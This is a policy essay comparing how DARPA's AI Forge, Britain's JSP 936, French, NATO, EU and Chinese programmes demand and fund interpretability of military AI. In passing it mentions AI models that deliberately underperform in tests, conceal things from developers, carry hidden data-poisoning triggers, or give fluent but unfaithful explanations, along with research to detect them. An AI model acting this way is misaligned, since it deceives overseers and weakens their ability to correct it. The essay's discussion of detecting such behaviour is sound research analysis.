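DARPA (2026) amended the CLARA call to set that programme's start for 22 June, three weeks after the launch of AI Forge. Unlike CLARA, AI Forge originated in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The White House observed that technologists often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI difficult to use in defence and wherever else "lives are at stake", as Breaking Defense reported in *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'*. The plan recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. It was not an executive order, so DARPA was not formally required to follow the recommendation.

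The White House was concerned with language models that others had already built, whereas the XAI teams had mostly explained models they trained themselves. The White House also treated interpretability as a means to deployment. An alignment researcher might instead use interpretability to decide that nobody should deploy a model. The passage that Breaking Defense quotes doesn't mention that use, though it doesn't exclude it.

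DARPA developed the AI Forge programme with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of a government standards institute. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen agencies from the intelligence community and the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The programme's founding report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, lists 15 research challenges that the participants agreed on.

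Before the XAI programme, DARPA spent a year surveying researchers. For AI Forge, the participants it names are companies and government bodies, and universities joined after the challenges were set. All the frontier labs have their own interpretability teams, so part of what reads as a military requirement may have started as a company's research agenda. The report does not attribute individual challenges to anyone, so readers cannot tell from the text whether this happened.

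DARPA published the report on 1 June 2026. In the launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), the agency argued that many AI problems important to national security remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. That is plausible for a problem such as keeping information at different classification levels apart, but less convincing for interpretability, on which the companies already spend their own money. They may, however, lack a reason to turn their findings into something an officer can use.

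The founding report also states that DARPA wants to reduce the risk of these research directions so that frontier companies will invest in them, and to help "steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities that national security needs. Funding agencies rarely put their intent to influence a field so clearly in writing. It is unclear whether this will work, and the companies might instead end up steering the military, because DARPA's programme page offers them "national security credibility" and a chance to help shape how the next generation of AI systems is verified.

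### What the report asks researchers to do

In the interpretability part, DARPA seeks what it calls "operational interpretability", which it contrasts with explanations in routine settings. It wants methods that are scalable, verifiable and suited to the user's role. The methods should cover both a model's internal mechanisms and the behaviour of black-box systems, and DARPA wants to measure them with benchmarks based on real missions.

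The most ambitious of the five challenges is to identify what causes a model's decisions. DARPA complains that many current methods show only that a feature correlates with a decision, which is a fair description of feature attribution methods such as LIME. For national security, DARPA wants testable claims about which parts of the model produce a decision, how those parts will behave under stress, and how their logic changes while the system is running.

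A researcher could test the claim about causes by intervening on the truck classifier's activations that respond to long cylinders. To test the claim about stress, the researcher would have to predict how smoke, camouflage or a low sun would affect the classifier before running it on those images. The claim about shifting logic barely applies to a classifier with fixed weights, but it would apply to a language model agent that accumulates documents and instructions over a week of work.

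The list so far is mechanistic interpretability, and an alignment researcher could have written it. But DARPA also wants operators to be able to "accurately predict, explain, and audit" what the model does. An analyst with forty marks to review in a morning will not study activations, but could use a warning derived from them, for instance that the classifier's launcher labels are unreliable for any vehicle with a long load. Such a warning would give operators an explanation based on a mechanistic finding. An evaluator could check the finding by intervening on the model, and the warning by testing whether operators who had read it predicted the model's failures better.

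It is hard to say how often such a warning will be available. DARPA describes the existing work as academic proofs of concept. A mechanism may also be real but too complicated to explain in a short warning, in which case the test engineer could still use it but the operator could not. DARPA's demand is easier to meet if "operator" includes the people who test and maintain the system, and the report's wording is loose enough to allow that reading.

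In another challenge, DARPA asks researchers to find the cause of failures that occur only after a long series of steps, without access to the model's internals. For example, a supply-planning agent might misread a unit's location on Monday and send fuel to the wrong depot on Friday. An investigator could rerun the week with Monday's entry corrected and see whether the fuel goes to the right place. This would provide good causal evidence by changing the record of events rather than the model's internals, but it would not reveal why the agent misread the entry.

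DARPA wants tools that monitor behaviour continuously and keep verifiable records, so that operators can analyse errors and assign accountability. Such records are useful to a tribunal examining a strike months later, and a supplier could support the tools without handing over any model weights. DARPA may have set the challenge because the military often won't have the weights, though it does not give that as its reason.

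DARPA also wants software that turns a model's raw behaviour into explanations for different users, across text, images, audio and other sensor data, because experts can't write a custom analysis for every model and mission. It warns that this automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust to a dangerous degree, and asks for continuous verification so that helpful explanations do not become a means of deception.

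That warning is the biggest change from 2016, when the call invited techniques that would "rationalize" a model's behaviour from outside. Software then wrote stilted sentences, so a false explanation was likely to be clumsy. A current language model can write a smooth but entirely invented account of why another network classified a truck as a launcher, and an analyst would have no way to tell. DARPA does not specify how to verify explanations. If a second language model did the checking, someone would have to establish that it examined the network's computation and not just whether the explanation sounded right.

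With a language model that only writes text, researchers could ask why it produced a particular word. In its challenge on agents, DARPA writes that the problem becomes "Why did the system take this sequence of actions?" The answer may lie in how the agent formed a goal, made a plan, used a tool or updated its memory. When a monitor detects that an agent has departed from its intended behaviour, DARPA wants interpretability tools to generate testable hypotheses about the origin of that behaviour, and perhaps to trace it to a specific part of the training process.

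Alignment researchers will probably find this the second most familiar of the five, after the one on causes, because they too want to know whether bad behaviour came from a misunderstanding or from a goal the model learned. DARPA asks for techniques that reconstruct an agent's internal state. Reading the agent's written plan would be much easier, but the plan is itself an explanation and can be unfaithful, so it should not be enough by DARPA's own standard.

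The last of the five, on evaluating AI systems that do science, is only loosely about interpretability. It covers how people can check results in chemistry, biology and other subjects when the judges have less knowledge than the system, and how to test whether automated judges are reliable. The closest link to interpretability is in the challenge on causes, where DARPA suggests researchers could use the same tools to extract new concepts from models trained on scientific data.

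The other two parts of the report cover control, meaning techniques for keeping AI systems within human intent, and adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate attack. Hidden triggers, the subject of TrojAI, now fall under robustness, where DARPA asks for tests that detect a trigger's effects even when nobody can find the corrupted training data. Those tests can be purely behavioural, so a team could work on triggers under AI Forge without examining the model's internals.

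Unlike the 2016 call, the AI Forge report has no scheme for judging explanations. It mentions mission-relevant benchmarks for interpretability, and elsewhere says that success will consist partly of a durable public-private partnership. The programme's stated hypothesis, repeated in the launch announcement, is that the research can speed up adoption of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies. DARPA does not discuss the possibility that a method could show a widely used model to be unfit for targeting, which would be a success for operational interpretability but would slow adoption, at least for a while.

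### From five challenges to two

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals runs the programme's online platform, and its *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists four research areas for the second cycle: interpretability, control, adversarial robustness and AI assurance, which is new. The number of challenges has fallen from 15 to nine, including two in interpretability: "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability".

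Both fairly clearly derive from the first report. They are introduced with the question of whether people can detect failures early enough to act, and can establish what caused them and how to correct them. The word "causal" remains, as does the interest in prediction. The evaluation of scientific AI has moved to the assurance area, where it fits better. That area also includes a challenge on justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change.

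Judging by the titles alone, two topics no longer have their own challenges: producing explanations for different kinds of user, which included the warning about unfaithful narratives, and interpreting agents. Either could still appear within the remaining challenges, since an agent's actions can be an emerging failure. But the emphasis seems to have moved from analysts, who want to know whether to believe a particular output, to engineers and investigators, who want to know when a system will fail and why it failed.

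That would bring American defence research partway towards alignment research on the question of causes. "Failure" normally means a system doesn't do its job. A model that does its job well while concealing something from its developers has not failed yet, and whether research on it would qualify depends on how broadly DARPA interprets "emerging".

### What the award terms favour

DARPA does not appear to have announced any AI Forge awards by early December 2026. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The award conditions are therefore the best available evidence of what the funding will encourage. The effects suggested here are inferred from those conditions, and the first list of winners could prove them wrong.

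Each AI Forge project lasts twelve months. DARPA told universities in its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), that it expected to spend between $750,000 and $3 million or more on each project and to make several awards a year. The first cycle then capped each project's total budget at $1.5 million, including labour and overheads. That is within the range an XAI development team could expect per year, but those teams had about four years.

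A year is probably enough to take a technique that works on a small model and try it on a larger one. It is rather short for developing a new technique, and very short for a user study that depends on a technique not yet developed. Teams must also demonstrate their results to the programme's governing council, and this requirement favours work that will produce something to show. DARPA can reply that the field changes too quickly for four-year plans, and the XAI programme did abandon much of its own four-year plan. Successful teams might win further awards in later cycles, but they would have to compete again, perhaps against a different list of challenges.

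Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If two arrive from the same institution, evaluators read only the first that meets the rules, according to GovSignals. With 129 institutions, a cycle can attract at most 129 abstracts, which in the first cycle meant fewer than nine per challenge on average. A university with three good interpretability groups has to choose among them and its robustness specialists. Administrators probably make that choice, and they may prefer an established professor with a record of defence contracts to a younger one with a more unusual idea. University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* shows the selection process at an earlier stage, when the research office asked interested faculty to come forward by 16 June, six days before the university's single reply was due.

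The rule spreads the money and greatly reduces the number of proposals DARPA has to read, but the proposals AI Forge receives will cover only a small part of university research on interpretability. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, so there will be no independent proposals from the companies and non-profit organisations where much alignment research takes place. Industry partners may join a project if Riverside Research, the non-profit that handles the awards, approves them.

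The lead investigator and any co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take part, and someone on a skilled-worker visa may be the technical lead. However, every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs government approval before the pitch stage and must submit extra forms and identity documents. Because the field depends heavily on foreign students and postdoctoral researchers, some groups will be ineligible and others may leave people off the team to save time. DARPA's limits vary by programme. Another DARPA scheme bars Chinese citizens without permanent residence from serving as key personnel, but DARPA told a CLARA bidder that CLARA does not.

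AI Forge expects permissive open-source licences, preferably Apache 2.0, so anyone may reuse and modify the results, including commercially. The TrojAI and CLARA calls made similar requests, and the XAI programme had also preferred open source. If an AI Forge team finds a better way to test whether explanations are faithful, alignment researchers and militaries in other countries can use it as soon as it is released. Universities that hope to sell their methods have a reason not to take part. DARPA told those unable or unwilling to share their intellectual property not to respond to its request for information.

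The condition on computing may be the most important one for mechanistic work. The first cycle supported cloud access but not running models on a university's own machines, and GovSignals told applicants to estimate the computing power or "model credits" they would need. Applicants were to leave these costs out of their main budget, which is generous because the $1.5 million can then go mostly to people. But credits for a company's model usually only let researchers send inputs and see outputs. DARPA has promised university teams access to frontier-scale models, but has not promised access to the weights or activations that researchers need for causal interventions.

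A team with access only to a model's inputs and outputs could still study long-running failures and record what an agent did. For the challenge on internal mechanisms, it would need a company's cooperation or a model with public weights, which it could run and examine on rented machines. If it used the public model, someone would then have to show that its findings also held for the model the military was using.

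## Explainability requirements and funding in Britain, France, NATO and the EU

DARPA influenced research mostly through its research calls. In Europe, the clearest official demands for explainable military AI are in ethical principles and internal rules, while research money tends to come in small grants or as part of projects with other purposes. Whether the rules lead suppliers to pay for new methods depends on what they require and whom they bind.

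### Britain's principle and its directive

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five ethical principles for military AI. The third, "Understanding", requires that the relevant people appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and that designers build in ways for them to do so. The ministry suggested that this understanding might include the system's purposes, the environments it suits, how well it performs and how it can fail. An analyst who knew that the truck classifier does badly on long loads would have much of this understanding without an explanation of any particular label.

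The ministry conceded that some machine learning systems are difficult to explain fully. It therefore asked for the ability to audit "either the systems or their outputs", to a level that satisfies the people formally accountable for them. An auditor could check a classifier's outputs by running it on thousands of labelled photographs and counting the mistakes. Auditing the system itself might involve looking for the activations that respond to long cylinders. Because either kind of audit is enough, a supplier could comply by testing outputs alone, without paying for any research on the network's internals.

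Detailed instructions followed in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice, which staff apply as far as possible. The general principle is still a "must", and teams must also identify every group that deals with an AI system and work out how much each needs to understand. But most of the provisions that would produce an explanation use "should". Models should be interpretable, with appropriate explanations of their outputs and measures of uncertainty that people can follow, and interfaces should help users understand what the system is doing. A team that finds its analysts need to know more about the classifier could apparently meet the compulsory part with training and test results.

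The ministry relies on testing because, it says, explaining a single decision in terms a person can understand can be "difficult or impossible", and what matters is how well the system performs. The British directive starts from the overall level of risk, whereas DARPA started in 2016 from the individual decision that an analyst has to accept or reject.

A decent argument for the British position is that a commander can use a measured failure rate, while an unfaithful explanation may do more harm than none. But, as Boothby objected, a system may give acceptable answers in tests for the wrong reasons. The ministry partly deals with this by requiring tests at the edges of the conditions a system was designed for, and evidence that it behaves safely outside them. Those tests might catch a classifier that relies on the length of shadows, but probably not one that somebody had trained to ignore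 launchers with a certain pattern on the roof. To guard against such tampering, the ministry requires teams to analyse the risk of poisoned data and document where all training data came from, but IARPA had already judged this kind of safeguard insufficient when it designed TrojAI.

JSP 936 also describes what is lost when a network is trained rather than written by hand. Engineers normally split a requirement into a high-level part, what the software should do, and a low-level part, how it will do it, and then trace both to the code. In a hand-written program, an inspector could follow "detect launchers" down to the lines that measure the load. In machine learning, this tracing often fails at the low level because nobody wrote the "how". Teams must then show that the training method and the data together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. Mechanistic interpretability could in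 principle recover the "how" after training. This is perhaps its best opportunity in British policy, although the ministry did not ask for it.

### How binding the directive is

JSP 936 is an internal rule, not a statute. It binds ministry staff at every stage of a system's life, including staff who provide research, however immature the technology. It applies to suppliers through their contracts. Ministry teams must require a supplier to show that it is competent and to make a convincing case that any third-party software it uses has not undermined confidence in the product.

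Contracts "should" also cover access to data, algorithms and models, as well as people's need to understand the system. If the ministry had made access to models compulsory, its engineers could do white-box work more often. Instead, teams must consider security and intellectual property before sharing insights into a system. If they have good reason not to give full visibility, they should find another way to provide enough understanding.

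The ministry did create real duties around all this. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send a statement of ethical assurance to the ministry's second most senior civil servant every year, supported by evidence that others can audit. Each use of AI also gets an ethical risk rating, which determines who approves it:

- For a minor or moderate risk, approval stays within the organisation.
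- A major risk goes to a committee that oversees the whole of defence.
- A severe or critical risk goes to the same senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers.

If it is too uncertain whether a system is fit for use, the team must not adopt AI. This rule could give suppliers a commercial reason to invest in better evidence, perhaps including evidence about the system's internals.

But projects that can't comply with the directive may adapt its requirements, as long as they assess and manage the added risk. In a cover note, the ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools are still in development. The directive's second part, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page in a training tool made with the ministry's research organisation.

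The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon treats as an indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design, evidence and assure AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) came out of the senior officers' first years. A June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, listed by the research aggregator Pulse Augur, examined the practical difficulties of applying JSP 936. The ministry had promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

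### British research money

The ministry was paying for research on explanation well before it had a policy on it. It co-sponsored *Interpretable to Whom?*, which came out in 2018, four years before the principles, so they cannot have prompted it. The paper may have influenced the ministry's later guidance. Tomsett and colleagues distinguished the people around a system by what each needs from an explanation, and in JSP 936 the ministry tells teams to do much the same. The resemblance doesn't prove a connection, because the idea was common by 2024, and DARPA's managers had reached it too.

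The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) runs much of the ministry's research. One of its AI research projects helped produce a set of online cards to prompt discussion among teams building military AI. *The UK's AI Principles* divides "Understanding" into transparency, explainability and training suited to the context. *Principles into Practice* calls for full technical documentation, including the model's architecture and the history of its data, which would suit an engineer or investigator better than an analyst. The cards also say that JSP 936 emphasises explainability that lets operators comprehend and predict what a system does, but they omit the distinction between "must" and "should" that weakens the directive itself.

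This research funding is connected with explainability, but it produces better-informed project teams rather than new ways to look inside a network. A count of British defence grants with "explainable" in the description could easily mix the two kinds of research.

The AI Security Institute belongs to Britain's science and technology department, not the Ministry of Defence, and tests the most capable models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some of its researchers use white-box methods to look for models that deliberately underperform in tests, which is an alignment problem. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it also announced that the institute would work with Dstl on the risks of frontier AI. Despite this link to defence, the institute's interpretability work is meant to protect the public from what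 a model might do or help somebody do, not to help an analyst decide whether to trust a mark on a drone image.

### France: trusted models, then trusted suppliers

French policy usually speaks of *IA de confiance*, or trusted AI. The armed forces ministry's AI task force covered it in a September 2019 report, along with ethics, data, priority uses and the organisation of the field. *L'Intelligence Artificielle dans les systèmes de défense* (Krajecki and Serfaty, 2021) describes a guide to specifying and qualifying military systems that contain AI, with sections on data, computer security and whether people will accept the systems. It presents the guide as a way to raise awareness and help people think, so the guide was evidently not meant to be binding.

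In 2021 the ministry's Defence Innovation Agency financed a call named ASTRID IA, which listed trusted AI and explainable AI as separate items. Krajecki and Serfaty list reliability, robustness, verification and vulnerabilities under trusted AI. Under explainable AI they list the interpretability of techniques, their acceptability to the people who interact with them, and hybrid systems. A laboratory could therefore work on trusted AI without working on explainability. Interpretability and acceptability can also conflict, since a technique that specialists can interpret may be of no use to an operator, and an operator may accept a false explanation.

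According to MIO's *ANR ASTRID IA* (2021), France's national research agency ran the call and the Defence Innovation Agency paid for all of it. The aim was to support projects of both civilian and military interest. Explainable AI was one topic within one of the call's three areas. The other two areas were data from different kinds of sensor and the processing of language and speech. ActuIA's *A call for projects will be launched on artificial intelligence* (2021) gives a maximum grant of €300,000 for a project lasting 18 to 36 months. That is €100,000 to €200,000 a year, whereas DARPA had told each XAI team to expect at least $800,000 a year. A French grant could pay for one or two researchers to develop a technique, but hardly for an interface and user experiments as well.

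The ministry also paid for four research chairs through the national agency and signed an agreement on AI with the computing institute Inria in 2019. It signed a framework agreement with the research organisation CNRS in 2020, but their agreement on AI studies was still awaiting signature in May 2021. The ministry's research priorities are better evidence of its influence on explanation methods than these arrangements are. Krajecki and Serfaty stress problems that civilian funders are less likely to cover, including radar, sonar and infrared data, and systems that must work in unknown or hostile surroundings. If these priorities affected explanation methods at all, they may have done so through the data. Anyone can recognise pipes in the highlighted part of a photograph, but only a specialist can interpret a highlighted stretch of a sonar recording, so a team working on sonar would have more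 reason to look for another form of explanation.

France reorganised the work in 2024, when a decree created AMIAD, a defence AI agency with its own research arm, according to the Ministère des Armées. The ministry's AI strategy of the same year aims to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces, according to Vie publique. AMIAD's *Défense et IA* (2024) lists trusted AI, language processing and foundation models among the subjects the research arm might take up. It also sets the goal of publishing at the best international level, which would let alignment researchers elsewhere read the results.

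The research arm opened on the campus of the École polytechnique on 4 March 2025, when the minister announced an investment of €15 million (Ministère des Armées, *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle*, 2025). That is less than one per cent of the more than €2 billion that France plans to spend on defence AI by 2030, according to a hearing of the Assemblée nationale in January 2025. Only part of the €15 million would go to trusted AI, and only part of that to explainability.

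Catherine Vautrin, who became armed forces minister in October 2025, later designated defence AI an essential security interest. The ministry's statement, reproduced in AASSDN's *Intelligence artificielle l’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, emphasises sovereignty, controlling France's dependence on others and using trusted suppliers. But a trusted French company can still deliver a classifier that nobody understands. However, a ministry that owns its models has the weights, so its researchers can do causal interventions that a customer renting a foreign model through the cloud usually can't.

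Much of the French work on trusted AI takes place in industry, where military and civilian motives are difficult to separate. The defence procurement agency, the DGA, takes part in DEEL, a transatlantic project on reliable and certifiable AI for critical aerospace systems, according to ActuIA. Aircraft makers need certification for both airliners and fighters. IRT SystemX's *Chapitre IA de confiance* (2025) makes explainability one of the principles of its work on critical industrial systems, and mentions European regulations, including the AI Act, that its industrial partners must comply with. The institute coordinated Confiance.ai, a French programme on trusted AI whose members included Thales, Safran and Naval Group. All three sell to armed forces, but the state financed the programme as industrial policy. Methods developed in the programme could therefore be used in weapons even if no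 defence ministry had requested them.

### NATO's principle

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in its AI strategy of October 2021. The third, "Explainability and Traceability", is that AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures. The wording is close to the American defence principle of traceability from 2020. It emphasises documentation, so that an investigator can find out which data a system learned from and who checked it. The strategy doesn't define "appropriately" or specify who should be able to understand the applications.

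NATO and its members "commit" to the principles in its AI strategy, which serve as a baseline for countries without their own. But the strategy is not a treaty and carries no penalty, and members may check compliance through national procedures. A country could probably treat a test report as a sufficient explanation without violating the wording.

The alliance then set up a review board, which NATO (2022) describes as the focal point for putting the principles into practice. The board's first task was to develop a "user-friendly" certification standard. JSP 936, which Britain issued two years later, describes that standard as still in development. The principles also cover autonomous systems that use AI, so explainability formally applies to a drone as well as to an analyst's software.

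NATO's revised strategy, published in 2024, repeats the names of the six principles but adds nothing about explanation, even though generative AI was the main reason for the revision. It does add a call for a network of test centres that can determine whether an application is safe and consistent with the principles. Taken literally, this would require someone to work out how to test whether a system is "appropriately understandable", which would be a real contribution to research. But the strategy doesn't specify a method, and a test centre under time pressure may well measure accuracy and robustness instead, because they are easier to measure.

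NATO has little money of its own to spend on explainable AI research. Its Science and Technology Organization brings national experts together in research groups, and member countries normally pay for their own participants. The 2024 strategy also mentions the alliance's Science for Peace and Security Programme, which supports projects, workshops and training with partner countries. A NATO report on explainable AI is therefore better evidence that national defence laboratories were already interested in the subject than that the alliance demanded it.

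### The European Union's exemption and its defence fund

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding law on explanation among the four, but it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and the systems must keep automatic logs. If the truck classifier's maker also sold it to a police force, the act could cover the police version but would not cover the army's.

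The exemption probably weakens the military's influence on explanation methods, at least in Europe. A company that sells to both civilian and military customers has to satisfy the civilian law anyway, and may give the army the same explanations. The army would then be using methods that engineers developed to meet civilian rules on hiring and policing.

The EU supports defence research through the European Defence Fund, which funds joint projects by companies and institutes from several countries. The fund's budget was €1.065 billion for 33 topics in 2025, according to the European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2025*. The 2026 budget is €1 billion for 31 topics, with half of the money supporting work on major defence capabilities, according to the Commission's *The European Defence Fund in detail*.

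Work on explainability tends to be part of projects about something else. When the consultancy Tikopro sought partners to bid on a topic about AI for military decision-making, it wanted expertise in wargaming and simulation, as well as engineers who knew reinforcement learning, multi-agent systems and explainable methods. At least three organisations from three countries must take part. One partner in such a consortium might build the explanations for a commander who wants to know why the software recommends a certain move, but the topic's budget would not show that partner's share.

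Robustness has been easier to find by name. The 2025 programme included research on risk, robustness and resilience for autonomous military vehicles, which shared a €54 million cyber category with cyber defence operations. The European Commission's *EDF Calls for Proposals 2026* lists €14 million for the cyber category, all of it for quantum-secured networks. The fund rotates its topics, so one year's change isn't a trend, but a laboratory that hired people for the 2025 topic could not count on a similar one the next year.

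The fund's requirements apply only to those who take its money. Its founding regulation also bars support for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. A bidder could meet that condition with an operator who can stop the weapon, even if the operator does not understand why it selected a target.

### Operators, investigators and internals

The table compares what the texts require for operators, investigators and people who want to know how a model works. It includes the AI Act because the Act governs many defence suppliers' civilian products.

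| Text | Help for the operator | Records for an investigator | Knowledge of internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| British JSP 936, 2024 | Explanations recommended, sufficient understanding compulsory | Compulsory for approvals, data and risk decisions | Not required |
| French ASTRID IA call, 2021 | Acceptability to users, as a research subject | Not a stated subject | Interpretability of techniques, as a research subject |
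| NATO strategy, 2021 | "Appropriately understandable" | Review methods, sources and procedures | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, civilian high-risk systems | Compulsory | Automatic logs compulsory | Not generally required |

The European rules are firmest on record-keeping, but even the records they require would be of limited use after a mistaken strike. Under JSP 936, an investigator should be able to find out who approved the truck classifier, how they rated its risk and which data trained it. But the directive does not require teams to record why the classifier marked that truck, which Tomsett and colleagues thought a tribunal would need to know.

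No text in the table requires a supplier to identify the computation that produced an output. The French call comes closest, but it offered grants and imposed no duty. By 2026, DARPA was using AI Forge to ask for testable claims about which parts of a model cause its decisions. The European changes of 2025 and 2026 focused instead on handbooks and senior officers in Britain, and on national control of models in France.

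This evidence doesn't show whether military demand changed the research itself. A French team may have won an ASTRID grant for a project it had planned for years, and described radar images in the application because the ministry was interested in radar. A British supplier may have commissioned a new method to satisfy one clause in a secret contract. The public documents would look the same in both cases. Comparing the winners' papers from before and after the grant would be a better test. The British directive is especially hard to use as evidence, because a team can comply by adopting an existing method, by testing more, or by recording why it did neither.

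## Explainability requirements and funding in China, India, Japan and Australia

The research calls and rules described so far come from the United States and Europe, but a United Nations report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), suggests that the demand for explanations does not simply reflect Western law and public opinion. The report summarises views that governments submitted on military AI, and several governments were concerned about the explainability of systems "often referred to as 'black boxes'".

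Egypt wanted all software, algorithms and designs for military AI to remain subject to human review and to "the principle of explainability". On paper, that is stricter than NATO's wording, "appropriately understandable". Indonesia listed explainability among the ethical principles that states should promote. Israel recommended legal reviews, oversight by senior officials and a responsible chain of human command, but did not include explanation.

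Diplomats can endorse a principle that their defence ministry does not fund. Among countries outside the Western alliances, China provides the most evidence about what its military specialists think and what the state funds.

### Chinese military authors on opaque AI

Sam Bresnick works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that translates and analyses Chinese documents. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to using it. Officers or researchers from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Over three-quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the government.

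Many of these authors worried that commanders would not trust recommendations from a system that could not explain them. One described explainability as a main bottleneck for AI. Another argued that poorly explained algorithms would be risky in nuclear command and control or in early-warning systems, where a false alarm could start a war. Authors also feared that untrustworthy systems would hit civilians or friendly forces, and that soldiers who distrusted the systems would use them badly or not at all.

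Apart from the nuclear cases, most of this would have fit in Gunning's 2016 slides for bidders. It also contradicts the view, which Bresnick found in some American discussions, that China has few misgivings about putting unreliable AI into weapons.

The papers Bresnick reviewed were much less specific about remedies. For the shortage of combat data (China has not fought a war in over four decades), they proposed learning from small samples, simulation, and combining data with human knowledge in a form that machines can use. For insecure networks, they suggested blockchain and zero-trust designs. Bresnick reports no comparable proposal for making a model explain itself. Some papers predicted that explainability would become a focus of future AI development, but that prediction doesn't identify a method for researchers to develop.

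They made more suggestions about testing. Several wanted common standards for evaluating intelligent weapons, and some wanted standard datasets for testing missiles that use AI. They also recognised that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. This is one of the better arguments for looking inside a model, because knowing how it works might help predict its behaviour in untested situations. According to Bresnick, though, they mostly proposed more testing, first of each component and then of the whole system.

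At least one Chinese group, in Xian, has worked on an air combat system that could explain its decisions, and the reasons for its moves, to humans, according to Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post. Pilots might well find these explanations useful, but they may not be faithful to how the system actually makes decisions. An evaluator could check by changing whatever the system gives as its reason, such as the enemy's altitude, and seeing whether it still makes the same move.

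### What secrecy and translation hide

Bresnick acknowledges limits to how far the articles can be trusted. Many of the writers do not belong to the PLA and may know little about its best systems, while those who do know could hardly publish the details. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so he counted a recommendation to develop something as a sign that China lacked it. This is a reasonable way to read cautious writers, but it risks treating an ordinary wish for progress as an admission of weakness. Censors may also have removed whole publications.

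Bresnick searched for articles whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, or AI with weapons. The search would have missed an engineer's paper on explaining a sonar classifier if the abstract never mentioned weapons. It probably favoured strategists who worry about escalation over engineers who work on explanation methods, which may partly explain why the remedies look so thin. Bresnick also gives examples of concerns about explainability but doesn't count them, so the share of authors who raised such concerns is unknown.

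The Chinese word 可解释性 can mean either "explainable" or "interpretable", as CSET's translators point out in a footnote to a Chinese funding guide. DARPA chose between the two English words deliberately, but Chinese authors have only one word for both. An author who complains that neural networks have weak 可解释性 may want a reason that a commander can follow, or an account of the computation that would satisfy a mechanistic interpretability researcher. The translator has to pick one English word, and a reader who sees "explainability" will naturally assume the author wants a reason for the commander.

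### Control in China's official statements

Chinese officials put more weight on control. In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations arms control conference, urging states to make the technology safer, more reliable and more controllable, and to keep weapons under human control. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same terms in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the country's contribution to the UN report. It recommended a system of testing and assessment, management by category and level of risk, better training, and domestic rules to improve "safety, reliability and controllability". None of these recommendations mentions explanation.

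A commander with a reliable off switch has some control over an AI system without any explanation, but control over a decision is little use if the commander has no basis for disagreeing with the system. Some of the writers Bresnick studied discussed explainability and control together, and one of their fears was that people might lose control of AI systems altogether, a concern close to that of alignment researchers.

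### China's civilian research plan

The clearest Chinese money for explanation is civilian. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which mainly supports basic research, runs a major research plan on explainable and generalisable AI. In the plan's guide for 2022, NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022), the foundation said that it wanted to end the "black-box algorithm" state of deep learning by combining rules with learning. DARPA sought proposals for its own combination of the two, ANSR, in the same year. NSFC's guide for 2026, published under the same title, keeps the plan's three scientific problems:

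- the basic principles of deep learning, including why a network's performance depends so much on the settings that engineers choose before training
- new methods that are accurate, explainable and general, and that need few labelled examples
- applications in science

NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) includes some topics that would interest an alignment researcher. NSFC offered grants for theoretical work on grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training examples starts to get new examples right after much more training. It also wanted research on how large models reason in several steps and how they learn from examples in the prompt. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the same phenomena, but NSFC described most of this work as mathematical theory and did not ask teams to find the responsible parts of a network.

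Other topics in the guide applied explainable AI to science and medicine, including working out networks of chemical reactions and diagnosing rare diseases. Another combined logic with deep learning to prove theorems automatically, which resembles the automated proofs that DARPA later asked for in CLARA. The priorities for 2023 had been similar, with medicine, biology, physics, materials science and mathematics all prominent in NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects* (2023).

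Unlike DARPA in the XAI programme, NSFC did not require an explanation interface or an experiment with users, so a Chinese team could spend its whole grant on the theory of training. If funders' conditions affect which methods researchers develop, Chinese work under this plan should lean towards theory and scientific models. Comparing the two programmes' published papers would be a fair test of this.

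The sums for 2025 were modest. NSFC planned about 15 small exploratory grants of RMB 400,000 each, six larger ones of RMB 3 million, and three for big combined projects at RMB 8 million to 12 million:

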